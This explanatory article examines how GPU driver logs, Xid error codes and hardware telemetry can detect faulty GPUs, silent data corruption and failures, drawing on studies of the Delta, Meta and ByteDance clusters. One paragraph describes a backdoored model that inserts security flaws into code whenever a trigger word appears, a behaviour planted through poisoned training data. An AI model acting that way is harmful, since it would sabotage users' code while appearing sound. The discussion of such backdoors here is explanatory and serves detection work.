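# Detecting faulty GPUs and backdoored models from driver logs and hardware telemetry

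## GPUs, driver logs, telemetry, silent corruption and model backdoors

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations at once. Companies train large AI models on clusters of thousands of GPUs that run one job for weeks or months. Driver logs and telemetry record how these GPUs behave. The driver, the software that a server's operating system uses to control a GPU, writes error messages to the system log. Telemetry consists of regular readings from sensors and counters on the chip, such as temperature, power, clock speed and memory errors.

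Operators already use driver logs and hardware telemetry to find GPUs that break or slow down. It is much less clear how far these records help detect GPUs that compute wrong results without reporting an error, or models that carry a hidden backdoor. In both cases, the job may keep running while the hardware looks healthy. How useful the records are depends largely on what produces each one and which events it leaves out.

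### One model on thousands of GPUs

A large language model consists mainly of billions of numbers called weights. Training repeats one step many times. The model processes a batch of text, and the training program measures the error in the model's predictions. For each weight, the program then computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. It adjusts the weights and starts on the next batch.

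One GPU cannot train the largest models alone, so engineers combine several ways of dividing the work. Data parallelism gives each group of GPUs a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The groups combine their gradients after each step so that every copy gets the same update. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers of the model on different GPUs, and tensor parallelism divides the matrix multiplications within a layer. Meta, for example, trained its Llama 3 model with 405 billion weights on 16,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) notes that when work is divided this way, a fault in a single node (one server in the cluster) can disturb the whole run.

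A faulty GPU can halt training or silently corrupt the model. The groups of GPUs wait for one another before each update, so if one GPU stops responding, they all stop, and the job has to restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. If a GPU keeps running but produces a wrong number, its gradient enters the combined update and introduces the same error into every copy of the model. Comparing the copies afterwards would not reveal the error, because they would all agree.

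### From a hardware event to a line in the log

The driver for NVIDIA's GPUs reports errors as Xid messages, each with a number for the type of error. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* gives this example:

`NVRM: Xid (PCI:0000:5a:00): 79, GPU has fallen off the bus.`

The bus is PCI Express, the connection between the GPU and the rest of the server. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot GPU VMs*, the event starts with a hardware problem that makes the GPU disappear from this connection. The driver, which runs on the server's main processor, finds that it can no longer communicate with the GPU and prints the line to the kernel log, the operating system's record of low-level events. On Linux, logging software typically copies the line to a file such as /var/log/messages, where administrators can search for "NVRM: Xid".

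The part in brackets is the GPU's address on the bus, 79 is the error code, and the remaining text is specific to that error. According to NVIDIA's *Working with Xid Errors*, a separate line before the first Xid in the file holds the GPU's permanent identifier. After a repair, that identifier distinguishes a replacement card from the original, since both can have the same bus address if they used the same slot.

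The driver, not the GPU, writes the message, so a dead GPU can still appear in the log. For the same reason, an event that neither the driver nor the chip's own error circuits detect produces no line.

An Xid message can come from a hardware problem, NVIDIA's software or the user's program, according to NVIDIA, so the message alone doesn't identify the cause. NVIDIA says that most often the driver has programmed the GPU incorrectly or something has corrupted the commands sent to the GPU. A message about access to invalid memory usually results from a bug in the program, but a bad PCI Express connection could corrupt a command and cause nearly any error. Google Cloud therefore responds differently to different codes, and sends a machine to repair after Xid 79. It attributes Xid 109, a timeout when the GPU switches between tasks, to driver bugs that newer versions fix. In most cases it treats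 Xids 13 and 31 as program errors, though it says failing hardware can occasionally cause them too.

For GPUs of the Ampere generation (2020) and later, NVIDIA publishes a catalog in the form of a spreadsheet, which leads from a code to an action in four steps:

1. The operator keeps the complete message with its timestamp and any accompanying Xids, and notes the GPU model and driver version.
2. The operator looks up the code. Xids 144 to 150, which concern NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, need further decoding of the fields in the message.
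3. The operator goes through a list of rules for combinations of Xids, in order of priority, and applies the first rule whose conditions all hold. If none matches, the entry for the single code applies.
4. The rule or entry yields keywords such as RESTART_APP, RESET_GPU or CONTACT_SUPPORT, and a further worksheet defines what each of them requires.

Under NVIDIA's guidance, operators sometimes need to check an accompanying Xid 154 for the recovery action. An automatic detector that counts each Xid code separately loses the combinations of codes on which this guidance depends.

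### What NVML and DCGM sample

Two NVIDIA tools supply most of the telemetry. NVML is a library that reads a GPU's sensors and counters. DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager) monitors many GPUs together and can also run diagnostic tests on them. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the readings that the company's fleet-monitoring software collects, with a reason for each. The main groups are these:

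| Group | Readings | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Clocks | Speed of the compute units and memory; time at reduced speed, by cause | Finding a GPU that runs below its normal speed |
| Temperature and power | GPU and memory temperature, power draw, power limit, total energy | Explaining why the clock fell |
| Activity | Share of time in which compute units, tensor cores and memory are busy | Finding an idle or overloaded GPU |
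| Memory errors | Recent and lifetime error counts, remapped rows, failed remaps | Deciding which GPU to retire |
| Links | Traffic, transmission errors and retries on NVLink and PCI Express | Finding a bad cable or connector |
| Driver errors | Xid errors | Prompting a look at the log |

The operator mostly decides how often these readings are collected. In DCGM, a monitoring program specifies the readings, the GPUs and the interval, and each sample is timestamped, as NVIDIA's *Fields and Watches* describes. DCGM samples the activity metrics once a second by default, with a minimum interval of 100 milliseconds, according to NVIDIA's *Profiling*. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives the same minimum for the activity metrics that NVML offers on Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and later generations. Routine monitoring can be far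 slower. DCGM Exporter, which makes the readings available to monitoring systems, collects them every 30 seconds by default, according to NVIDIA's *Collecting GPU Telemetry*. Shorter intervals and more readings use more computing resources, and NVIDIA recommends the slowest rate that still serves the purpose.

The sampling interval matters more for some readings than for others. Temperature is a gauge, meaning it describes one moment, so a brief spike between two samples goes unrecorded. A memory error count is cumulative, so it includes errors that occurred between samples, but a high count may date from months ago, and the operator has to subtract an earlier reading to find recent errors. Activity metrics are averages over the interval.

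A demonstration on NVIDIA's page about these metrics shows how coarse such an average is. A test program ran an A100 GPU at about 253 trillion half-precision operations a second. For each second, DCGM reported three numbers, including a tensor-core activity of about 0.93. The readings measure how busy the chip was. They contain none of the program's results, so they don't directly indicate whether those results were right.

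### Error checks in memory and on links

GPU memory checks its data with an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits with each word so that the hardware can correct one flipped bit per word and detect two. Google Cloud says such errors are expected over a GPU's lifetime. A corrected error should not affect the program. A double-bit error always interrupts the workload, and the driver reports it as Xid 48.

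NVIDIA's data-center GPUs from the Ampere generation onwards limit the effects of uncorrectable memory errors. Such an error normally affects only the application that encounters it, while other programs on the same GPU continue, according to NVIDIA's *Error Containment*. The driver terminates the affected application and marks the surrounding page of memory as unusable, as NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors* describes. At the next GPU reset, the hardware permanently replaces the failing row of memory with a spare one, a process called row remapping. A GPU supports up to 512 such replacements, according to NVIDIA's *Row Remapping*. Containment is arguably less useful for a large training job, because the job usually occupies the whole GPU and is itself the application that the driver terminates.

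Each stage has its own code. Xid 63 means that the GPU recorded a remapping, and Xid 64 means that it failed to record one, for instance because a memory bank has no spare rows left. Xid 94 indicates a contained error. Xid 95 indicates an uncontained error, which is rare and can affect everything on the GPU. Google Cloud lists Xids 94 and 95 among application errors in one part of its guide, but says in another that neither code establishes the root cause without the Xids that accompany it.

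The links between chips also check for errors. NVLink uses a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which compares the data that arrives with a short checksum. If the receiver does not acknowledge a packet, the sender resends it, which NVIDIA calls a replay. PCI Express also resends data, and DCGM counts the retries on both links. A steady rise in these counts suggests a poor cable, connector or circuit board.

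These mechanisms protect data while a chip stores or sends it. The memory-error counters in NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*, the full list of DCGM readings, cover the main memory, the caches, the register file and the shared memory of the compute units. They leave out the arithmetic units that produce the data, including the tensor cores that multiply matrices, and much of the control logic that schedules the work. The hardware catches some control faults by other means, such as a check for invalid instructions. But Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* that faults in unprotected logic can still corrupt results silently, and *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* also notes that existing checks do not reach every hardware block.

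If a faulty multiplier returns 13 for 3 × 4, the memory stores 13 with correct check bits and the link delivers it with a matching checksum, so neither check detects the error.

### Four cases to keep apart

The simplest case is a fault that the driver reports. When a GPU falls off the bus, the driver logs Xid 79 with the GPU's address, and the job stops. The operator can identify the GPU from the log but may not know why it failed.

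A slow GPU may produce no error message. When a GPU overheats, the hardware protects it by lowering its clock to half the normal speed or less, which is called a thermal slowdown. Google Cloud warns that its H100 and H200 machines can lose performance if their GPUs stay above 87 °C under load. Since the other GPUs wait at the end of each step, one hot GPU can slow down thousands of others. Telemetry is well suited to detecting thermal slowdowns because it includes temperature, clock speed and the cause of the slowdown, but machines can also be slow for other reasons.

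Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result from hardware that reports no error. Tung and colleagues use a classification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group, in which a hardware fault can be benign (the output is unaffected), corrected, detected but uncorrectable, or silent. Some silent errors come from a transient event, such as a cosmic ray that flips a bit once. Others come from a GPU with a manufacturing defect or wear that corrupts results repeatedly, sometimes only under certain temperatures, voltages or workloads.

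*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. The model routed each token, or piece of text, to one of several sub-networks, and the program counted the tokens in advance to reserve memory. A hardware error corrupted this bookkeeping, and some lines of code later the program stopped because two blocks of data no longer had matching sizes. The error message pointed to code that was correct, so the developers suspected a software bug. The corruption was "silent" in the sense that the hardware did not report it. It eventually stopped the program, but nothing in that failure identified a GPU.

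In the fourth case, a backdoored model, the hardware works properly. A model backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a model might write sound code but add a security flaw whenever the request contains a particular nonsense word. An attacker could have planted this behaviour with manipulated training examples. The weights encode the harmful behaviour and the GPUs multiply them correctly, so there is no error for ECC to detect or the driver to log. Telemetry could reveal the backdoor only indirectly, if at all, through a difference in the amount, timing or type of computation. This differs from a hardware backdoor, which is a hidden access path in the chip itself.

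### Precision, recall and false alarms

A method that looks for any of these problems can fail in two ways: it can miss a real case, or it can raise an alarm over a healthy one. Three measures describe the result. Consider an invented detector that checks each GPU once in a cluster of 10,000, of which 10 are defective:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective GPUs | 8 | 2 | 10 |
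| Healthy GPUs | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 108 | 9,892 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of defective GPUs that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy GPUs that it flags, here 100 of 9,990, or about 1%. Precision is the share of flagged GPUs that are defective, here 8 of 108, or about 7%. An operator who removed every flagged GPU would take out more than twelve healthy ones for each defective one, despite the high recall and low false-positive rate.

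The low precision follows from the rarity of defects. If *p* is the share of GPUs that are defective, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* at 0.1%, healthy GPUs outnumber defective ones by almost a thousand to one, so the false-positive term dominates the denominator even when *f* is small. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%. Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is of little use here because a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.9%, higher than the 99.0% of the detector in the table.

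The unit used for the false-positive rate also matters. A detector that classifies every 30-second sample makes 2,880 classifications per GPU per day, or 28.8 million across the cluster. At a false-positive rate of one in a million classifications, it would still raise about 29 false alarms a day.

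## What driver logs record in working clusters

Field studies count the errors that drivers log over months or years of ordinary use. The most detailed one for recent GPUs covers Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer used by researchers across the United States. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) draws on 202 GB of Delta's system logs, covering 1,168 GPUs over 855 days. The final version, retitled *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), drops the A40, a GPU for lighter work, and compares 448 A100s with 608 of the newer H100s. The A100 logs cover 895 days, from October 2022 to March 2025, and the H100 logs cover the last 146 of those days. The figures below come from the final version unless attributed to the first.

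Delta differs from a cluster that trains one large model. Its users run physics and biology workloads as well as machine learning. About 74% of jobs use a single GPU, and only 2% use five or more. The GPUs are also under less strain. Utilization averages 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s, and temperatures average about 40 °C.

### From log lines to errors

Cui and colleagues first selected the Xid codes that are common and serious according to NVIDIA's manuals and Delta's engineers. They left out Xids 13 and 43, which usually come from users' programs.

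A malfunctioning GPU can repeat the same message while the driver tries to recover, so a raw count of lines would mostly measure how long these bursts last. The researchers therefore merged identical messages from the same GPU if each came within five seconds of the one before. Messages at 0, 2, 6, 10 and 30 seconds count as two errors, because only the last gap is longer than five seconds. Under this rule, a small difference in timing can change the count greatly. A fault that produces a message every three seconds for an hour counts once, while one that produces a message every six seconds counts 600 times. The exact window seems to matter little on Delta, because Cui and colleagues tried windows of 5 to 20 seconds for the first version and saw no notable difference.

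From the merged errors they computed the mean time between errors (MTBE):

MTBE of the system = hours observed / number of errors

MTBE per node = MTBE of the system × number of nodes

The A100s logged 3,857 errors of one type in 21,480 hours, or one every 5.6 hours on average. Across 106 A100 nodes, that is about one error per node every 590 hours.

To estimate whether one error leads to another, Cui and colleagues counted how often an error *e*₂ came right after an error *e*₁:

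P(*e*₂ | *e*₁) = number of *e*₁ errors followed by *e*₂ within five seconds / number of all *e*₁ errors

They applied this both to successive errors on one GPU and to errors on two GPUs in the same node. A short delay between two errors suggests that the first caused the second, but a loose connector that caused both would produce the same pattern.

Finally, the researchers matched errors to jobs using the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to nodes and records when each job ended and whether it failed. If a GPU error occurred in the 20 seconds before a failure, they classed the job as "GPU-failed". If several errors occurred in that window, they attributed the failure to all of them. They calculated the failure probability for an error by dividing the number of GPU-failed jobs that encountered it by the number of all jobs that encountered it.

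### A100 and H100 compared

The A100 data cover 9.6 million GPU hours and the H100 data cover 2.1 million, so equal counts would mean a rate more than four times as high on the H100.

| Error | Xid | A100 errors | H100 errors | A100 jobs failed / affected | H100 jobs failed / affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory management unit | 31 | 8,863 | 1,737 | 3,206 / 3,543 | 93 / 126 |
| GSP control processor | 119, 120 | 3,857 | 3 | 31 / 31 | – |
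| NVLink | 74 | 1,922 | 0 | 43 / 80 | – |
| Communication with power unit | 122, 123 | 77 | 0 | 40 / 41 | – |
| Fallen off the bus | 79 | 10 | 0 | – | – |
| Uncorrectable memory error | inferred | 34 | 24 | – | – |
| Failed row remapping | 64 | 0 | 8 | – | 3 / 3 |
| Contained memory error | 94 | 13 | 14 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
| Uncontained memory error | 95 | 11 | 19 | – | – |

Across all the selected codes, an A100 node had an error every 154 hours on average, and an H100 node every 292 hours. Xid 31 made up 60% of the A100 errors and 95% of the H100 errors. This code concerns the memory management unit, which translates a program's memory addresses into physical ones. Google Cloud treats it as a program error in most cases, so the overall mean time between errors (MTBE) may reflect users' programs more than the hardware. Without Xid 31, the MTBE per node would be about 380 hours for the A100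 and 6,340 hours for the H100, increasing the H100's advantage from a factor of two to about 17.

**Control processor.** The GPU System Processor (GSP) is a small processor on the GPU that runs some of the driver's work in place of the server's CPU. If it stops responding, the driver logs Xid 119 or 120. On the A100s, 99% of these errors either recurred or left the GPU unusable until someone reset it or rebooted the node. In October 2022, one job failed in the same second as a GSP timeout. Engineers began taking the node out of service 45 minutes later, and it returned to service 23 hours after that.

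GSP errors were also hard to predict from the log, because 99% had no other logged error before them. Delta's engineers noticed that they often occurred during heavy machine-learning benchmarks, and bugs in the processor's firmware can also cause them. The log contains 3,857 GSP errors after merging, but only 31 jobs encountered one, presumably because most occurred on GPUs that were idle or already down.

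The H100s had only three GSP errors. Cui and colleagues attribute the low count to newer drivers and the design of Delta's H100s, which NVIDIA builds into one module with the CPU, so the improvement may not fully carry over to H100s in ordinary servers.

**Power unit.** The power management unit controls the GPU's clock speed and voltage. When communication with it fails, the GPU may be unable to change its clock, and the driver logs Xid 122 or 123. On the A100s, an Xid 31 followed within five seconds in 88% of cases. An operator who looked only at that Xid 31 would probably search for a bug in the user's program. Such cases account for only about 68 errors, less than 1% of the Xid 31 errors on the A100s.

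**NVLink.** Of the 1,922 NVLink errors on the A100s, 42% affected two or more GPUs. Delta's engineers considered most of them harmless, and 37 of the 80 jobs that encountered one did not fail, possibly because they weren't using the link at the time. The H100s logged no NVLink errors, and the researchers checked that the links were working. They suggest better hardware and drivers as the reason, but also say that changes in how NVLink errors are logged may have contributed.

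### Memory errors and the 17-day fault

On average, an H100 ran for 88,768 hours between uncorrectable memory errors, while an A100 ran for 283,271 hours, 3.2 times as long. Much of this difference comes from memory size, since an H100 on Delta has 96 GB and an A100 has 40 GB. Per gigabyte, the H100's mean time between errors was only 24% lower.

These comparisons rest on counts of 24 and 34 errors. If the errors were independent, a 95% interval for the ratio of the two GPU models' error rates per GPU would run from about 1.9 to 5.4, so that difference is unlikely to be chance. The difference per gigabyte is small enough to be chance. Errors also tend to cluster on bad GPUs, which makes the real uncertainty larger. The H100s were in their first months of regular service, when weak parts often show up.

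The driver remaps a row after either a double-bit error or two single-bit errors at the same location, and it treats both cases as uncorrectable. Cui and colleagues therefore inferred the number of uncorrectable errors by adding up the successful and failed remappings. On the H100s, 8 of 24 remappings failed, which they attribute to a lack of spare rows. The H100 has 2.4 times as much memory as the A100 but the same limit of 512 remappings.

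According to the study, the recovery mechanisms "mitigated" 92% of the uncorrectable errors on the H100s, meaning that the GPU stayed usable. In 59% of cases the GPU remapped the row, and in another 33% the remapping failed but the GPU contained the error. The affected jobs generally failed, including all ten that encountered a contained error. Recovery times varied a lot. One H100 node was unavailable for about 19 hours after a double-bit error on 6 November 2024, but for only two minutes after a contained error five days later.

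Containment failed in the remaining 8% of cases, or about two of the 24 errors, yet the log contains 19 uncontained errors on the H100s. Most of these evidently either did not follow a logged memory error within five seconds or repeated an earlier failure. Counts of messages about the same kind of event therefore do not always match, even within one log.

In the first version, Cui and colleagues report that one uncontained memory error persisted for 17 days during Delta's test period because no monitoring was in place to prompt a reset of the GPU. The driver was logging the fault, but nobody acted on the messages. Delta's engineers say errors of this kind can flood the log and leave the GPU unusable. The final version covers only regular operation, in which they found no such long-lasting case.

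### What changed between the two versions

The first version's main finding was that GPU memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware. It rested on the A40s and A100s, because the H100s were still in early deployment and little used. In the final version, memory is the weak point of the H100. Several other figures moved as well:

| | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
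| GPUs | 1,168 (A40, A100, H100) | 1,056 (A100, H100) |
| Power-unit errors followed by Xid 31 | 82% | 88% (A100) |
| Jobs failing after Xid 31 | 59% | 90% (A100), 74% (H100) |
| Jobs failing after an NVLink error | 66% | 54% (A100) |
| Availability of a GPU node | 99.5% | 99.4% (A100), 99.3% (H100) |
| Spare GPUs for a month-long job on the whole cluster | 5–20% | 2–5% |

The two versions cover different GPUs and different months, so neither set of numbers is simply a correction of the other. The NVLink percentages come from 35 and 80 jobs, so a shift of that size is not surprising. The change for Xid 31 is harder to dismiss because both figures come from thousands of jobs. It suggests that the probability of failure depends heavily on which programs people run and how those programs handle errors. For example, some machine-learning software can skip the affected training step and continue,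 though this makes the model somewhat worse.

### Does the error explain the failed job?

Delta's users submitted 1.42 million jobs, of which about 178,600 failed. Only 3,359 of the failed jobs, roughly 2%, had a selected GPU error in their last 20 seconds. The causes of the other failures probably include program bugs, network or file system problems, and perhaps some GPU faults that the driver did not log.

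Coincidence can't explain many of the 3,359 matches. If the errors had been spread evenly over time, only about ten of the failed jobs would have had one in their last 20 seconds. A common cause is the more serious objection, because nearly 3,300 of the matches involve Xid 31. A bug in the user's program can cause both that message and the crash on a healthy GPU, but the job still counts as GPU-failed. This also limits the study's conclusion that memory errors are the primary cause of job failures on the H100s, which holds only if one excludes the 93 failures that came with an Xid 31.

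The case for causation is stronger for the other codes. All 31 jobs that encountered a GSP error failed, and a user's program is unlikely to keep running on a GPU whose control processor has stopped responding. The 20-second window can also miss failures caused by GPU errors. If a GPU hangs and the job waits several minutes before it exits, the error comes too early to count.

### Many errors, few bad GPUs

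The number of replacements is perhaps the most useful figure in the study for an operator who wants to find faulty GPUs. Delta's engineers replaced four A100s in 895 days because they no longer started up, and two H100s in 146 days because of memory errors and failed remappings. The logs contain about 3,700 errors for every replaced A100 and 900 for every replaced H100. At the H100 rates, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would log about 205 errors a day, all but nine or ten of them Xid 31, and would replace one GPU every four or five days. Two replacements are too few for a reliable projection, and a GPU can be faulty without being replaced. Still, an alarm for every logged error would be useless for deciding which GPUs to remove.

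Repeated errors are more informative. For the first version, Cui and colleagues recalculated the MTBE without the worst GPUs for each type of error. It rose from 67 to 190 hours per node, so a small number of GPUs accounted for most of the errors.

The log also misses some failures, because a node can lock up before the driver writes anything. Delta's engineers recorded 27 such lockups on A100 nodes and nine on H100 nodes. Cui and colleagues call the effect negligible because these equal 0.18% and 0.49% of all logged errors, but that comparison understates the problem because so many of the errors are Xid 31. The 27 lockups outnumber the ten times an A100 fell off the bus, and the H100 nodes had only 84 logged errors other than Xid 31. Silent data corruption would appear in neither the driver log nor the engineers' record of lockups.

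### Interruptions in Meta's clusters

How often the whole job stops matters most in a large training run, so companies tend to count interruptions, whatever their cause. While Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*. The GPUs and their memory caused about half of them. The total is equivalent to one failure per 51,000 GPU hours. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs with the same rate would stop nearly five times a day.

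Research clusters are more like Delta, with many jobs of different sizes. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2025) covers 11 months of data from two clusters at Meta, one with about 16,000 GPUs and one with about 8,000. Researchers submitted roughly 7,200 jobs a day to the larger cluster and 4,400 to the smaller. The scheduler could remove a job after two hours to make room for another, and no job could run for more than seven days. In such a cluster, many jobs end early or unfinished for reasons unrelated to faulty hardware, and an analyst has to separate these from real failures before looking for a matching GPU error.

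Meta's newest figures come from Prometheus, a cluster in Ohio with hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Prometheus*, report that training the company's Muse Wonder models there was interrupted once every 47,000 GPU hours. Firmware fixes and other changes have since raised the interval to more than 54,000. More than 85% of the time in the main training runs went into useful work, and more than 90% in the reinforcement learning that followed.

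The interruption rate is thus close to Llama 3's, two years and one GPU generation earlier. Meta may not have counted interruptions in quite the same way both times, so small differences mean little. But the newer systems are harder to keep running. NVLink joins 72 GPUs into one unit in Prometheus, compared with eight in the H100 systems, and one failed GPU could interrupt the work of all 72.

Interruptions were far more frequent in the early months. The Russian technology site ServerNews, relaying Meta's account, reports about 1,000 a day for every 8,000 GPUs at first, and about 11 a day a year later. These counts include almost any problem that sends the job back to its last checkpoint, not only GPU failures. Eleven a day is one per 17,500 GPU hours, whereas one per 47,000 GPU hours would mean only about four a day, so the two figures must cover different periods or count different things.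 Meta's two targets are consistent with each other, since two interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs is close to one per 100,000 GPU hours.

Meta keeps spare GPUs running as one remedy. In each group of 72, only 64 work on the job, and the other eight are ready to take over. A failure still interrupts the job, but it resumes sooner. The spares make up 11% of the GPUs, more than the 2–5% that Cui and colleagues estimated in a simulation of a month-long job on 608 H100s. Their estimate depended mainly on recovery time. The job needed 5% spares if a node took 2.2 hours to return, and 2% if it took five minutes. In the simulation, a spare could be elsewhere in the cluster, while Meta wants one inside the same NVLink group.

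The links between GPUs also need monitoring. Prometheus has more than 600,000 NVLink connections, and the older of its two systems needs more cabling because it spreads each group of 72 GPUs over two racks, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*. Even a slight loss of signal quality can make a link drop and recover repeatedly, according to ServerNews. Meta now monitors the telemetry continuously and stress-tests the systems before they enter service to find unreliable links before they interrupt a training run.

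## Predicting GPU failures from telemetry

To test whether GPU failures can be predicted, researchers give a program only the telemetry from before each recorded failure and check whether it flags the GPU while the operator still has time to act. With a day's notice, an operator can move the job elsewhere and inspect the suspect machine, rather than having to locate the fault after the job slows or crashes.

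### How Falcon turns readings into alerts

The most detailed recent test comes from ByteDance. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Falcon, a system that learns from telemetry and the company's maintenance tickets. Each ticket records the faulty GPU, the type of fault and when it occurred. The researchers chose four types that had plausible warning signs and enough tickets with continuous earlier readings: overheating, abnormal power behaviour, failure to remap a bad row of memory, and uncorrected memory errors above a limit that ByteDance sets. The results therefore cover faults that looked predictable from the outset, and do not cover GPUs that fall off the bus.

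Falcon reads each sensor and counter every minute. It fills gaps by linear interpolation and records how much data was missing. It then summarizes a stretch of time by computing averages, changes and slopes for temperature, power, clock speed and link traffic. For memory errors and Xid messages, it counts new events instead, because an average over several hours would dilute a single serious error.

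Most changes in these readings come from the job, not the hardware. Falcon therefore compares each GPU with the others on the same host that are simultaneously running the same task, a group of up to eight. If all eight warm to 78 °C, the job has probably become heavier, but if one is at 78 °C while the rest are at 65 °C, that GPU or its cooling is suspect. The comparison is less helpful when a fault affects the whole host, such as a cooling failure that heats all eight GPUs equally.

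A separate model for each fault type then estimates the probability of a ticket within the next six hours. Each model combines many decision trees, and the researchers chose the type of tree ensemble that performed best on validation data for that fault.

In the last step, Falcon issues an alert only if at least *N* of the latest *K* scores exceed a threshold. It then suppresses further alerts for the same GPU and fault during a cooldown period. Suppose that *N* is 3, *K* is 5, and random noise pushes 1% of a healthy GPU's scores over the threshold. If these errors were independent, three or more would occur in a given group of five only about once in 100,000. In practice, an unusual job can raise the scores for hours, so the errors are correlated and the benefit is smaller.

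### Results for four fault types

Sun and colleagues tested Falcon on 313 GPUs. They trained it on the first 60% of the period, chose its settings on the next 20% and tested it on the last 20%, so it never learned from events later than those it had to predict. They counted a failure as caught if any alert came in the 48 hours before the ticket, the window in which ByteDance's operators consider a warning useful. They published the rates below. The counts are the smallest whole numbers that reproduce those rates.

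| Fault | Failures caught | Recall | Correct alarms | Precision | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature | 12 of 15 | 80.0% | 12 of 19 | 63.2% | 23.0 hours |
| Remapping failure | 11 of 26 | 42.3% | 11 of 18 | 61.1% | 22.0 hours |
| Unknown power error | 7 of 10 | 70.0% | 7 of 32 | 21.9% | 35.6 hours |
| Uncorrected memory errors | 2 of 6 | 33.3% | 2 of 3 | 66.7% | 17.3 hours |

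Some of these rates are based on too few failures to be reliable. For uncorrected memory errors, catching two out of six is consistent with a true recall anywhere from 4% to 78%.

The lead times cover only the failures that Falcon caught. The researchers trained the models to recognize the last six hours before a ticket, but the typical first alert came much earlier, during a period that would have been labeled healthy in training. Signs of a fault may well appear that early, but a single alert at a random moment in a 48-hour window would also have a median lead time of 24 hours. The lead times alone therefore aren't evidence that Falcon had detected a developing fault.

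Falcon had the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on all four faults. For remapping failures, it only narrowly beat an LSTM, an older type of neural network for sequences, by 0.500 to 0.495. The LSTM caught 23 of the 26 failures, about twice as many as Falcon, but raised 44 false alarms instead of 7. Its median warning came 2.75 hours before the failure. An operator who only needs time to save a checkpoint might prefer the LSTM.

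The comparison included four competing methods, all learned models, but no simple rule such as an alert after a certain number of newly remapped rows. The warning signs of remapping failures include the remapping counters themselves, so it is unclear how much machine learning helps predict them.

Sun and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Each cell gives precision, then recall:

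| Fault | Full system | No *N*-of-*K* rule | No cooldown | One model for all faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature | 63% / 80% | 57% / 53% | 14% / 20% | 35% / 87% |
| Remapping failure | 61% / 42% | 29% / 69% | 50% / 19% | 21% / 81% |
| Unknown power error | 22% / 70% | 20% / 40% | 100% / 10% | 22% / 70% |
| Uncorrected memory errors | 67% / 33% | 20% / 33% | 25% / 33% | 19% / 50% |

As expected, dropping the *N*-of-*K* rule caught more remapping failures but raised many more false alarms. Removing the cooldown lowered recall for three of the four faults, which is surprising because removing it can only add alerts. Presumably the researchers chose new thresholds for each variant, in which case the table doesn't isolate the effect of any single rule. The separate models seem to help with three of the faults and make no difference for power errors.

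### Why the deployed system favours precision

ByteDance then ran Falcon for a month on more than 10,000 GPUs to predict remapping failures only. The system scored new telemetry every 20 minutes and kept only the first alert for each host within 48 hours. Engineers confirmed 40 of its 50 alerts, a precision of 80%. With so few alerts, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 90%. ByteDance keeps the total number of remapping failures confidential, so Falcon's recall, the share of those failures it caught, is unknown.

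After an alert, engineers move the work off the host and run diagnostics and stress tests. The alert counts as "confirmed" if these tests find a fault. The machine then goes to repair, so nobody can observe whether it would have failed on its own within two days.

For the deployment, ByteDance chose the threshold with the highest precision that still met a minimum recall, because every false alarm requires a migration, a round of tests and an engineer's time. It had previously optimized F1, which gives equal weight to precision and recall.

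Figures from another cluster give a rough idea of how precise an alert must be to be worth acting on. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers the training of a language model on 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The job saved a checkpoint about every 134 minutes during most of the training, and loading one took a median of 31 minutes. An unexpected failure would therefore waste about 98 minutes on average, 67 in lost work and 31 in loading. An operator who acts on an alert can wait for the next checkpoint, swap the machine and lose only the 31 minutes. On these assumptions, acting saves time on average if the alert has at least a 32% chance of being right. Diagnostics and labour raise this threshold. Falcon's alerts for power errors, which had 22% precision in the test, would not reach it.

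### Rare failures and false alarms

A predictor tested on a few hundred GPUs can look better than it would in a large cluster, where failures are rarer. If 10 of 10,000 GPUs will fail in the next 48 hours, a predictor with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate is correct in only about 7% of its alarms, as in the earlier example of defective GPUs. By the estimate from Lablup's cluster, the operator would spend about seven hours on restarts for each failure avoided, and avoiding that failure would save about an hour and a half.

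To find the false-positive rate *f* that a target precision *P* requires, one can rearrange the formula for precision, where *p* is again the share of GPUs that will fail and *r* the recall:

*f* = *pr*(1 − *P*) / ((1 − *p*)*P*)

A precision of 80% requires a false positive rate of 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.999 × 0.8), or about 0.02%. The predictor could flag only two healthy GPUs over the 48 hours, instead of about 100. If a system scores each GPU every 20 minutes and the scores are independent, that is about 1.4 false alarms per million scores.

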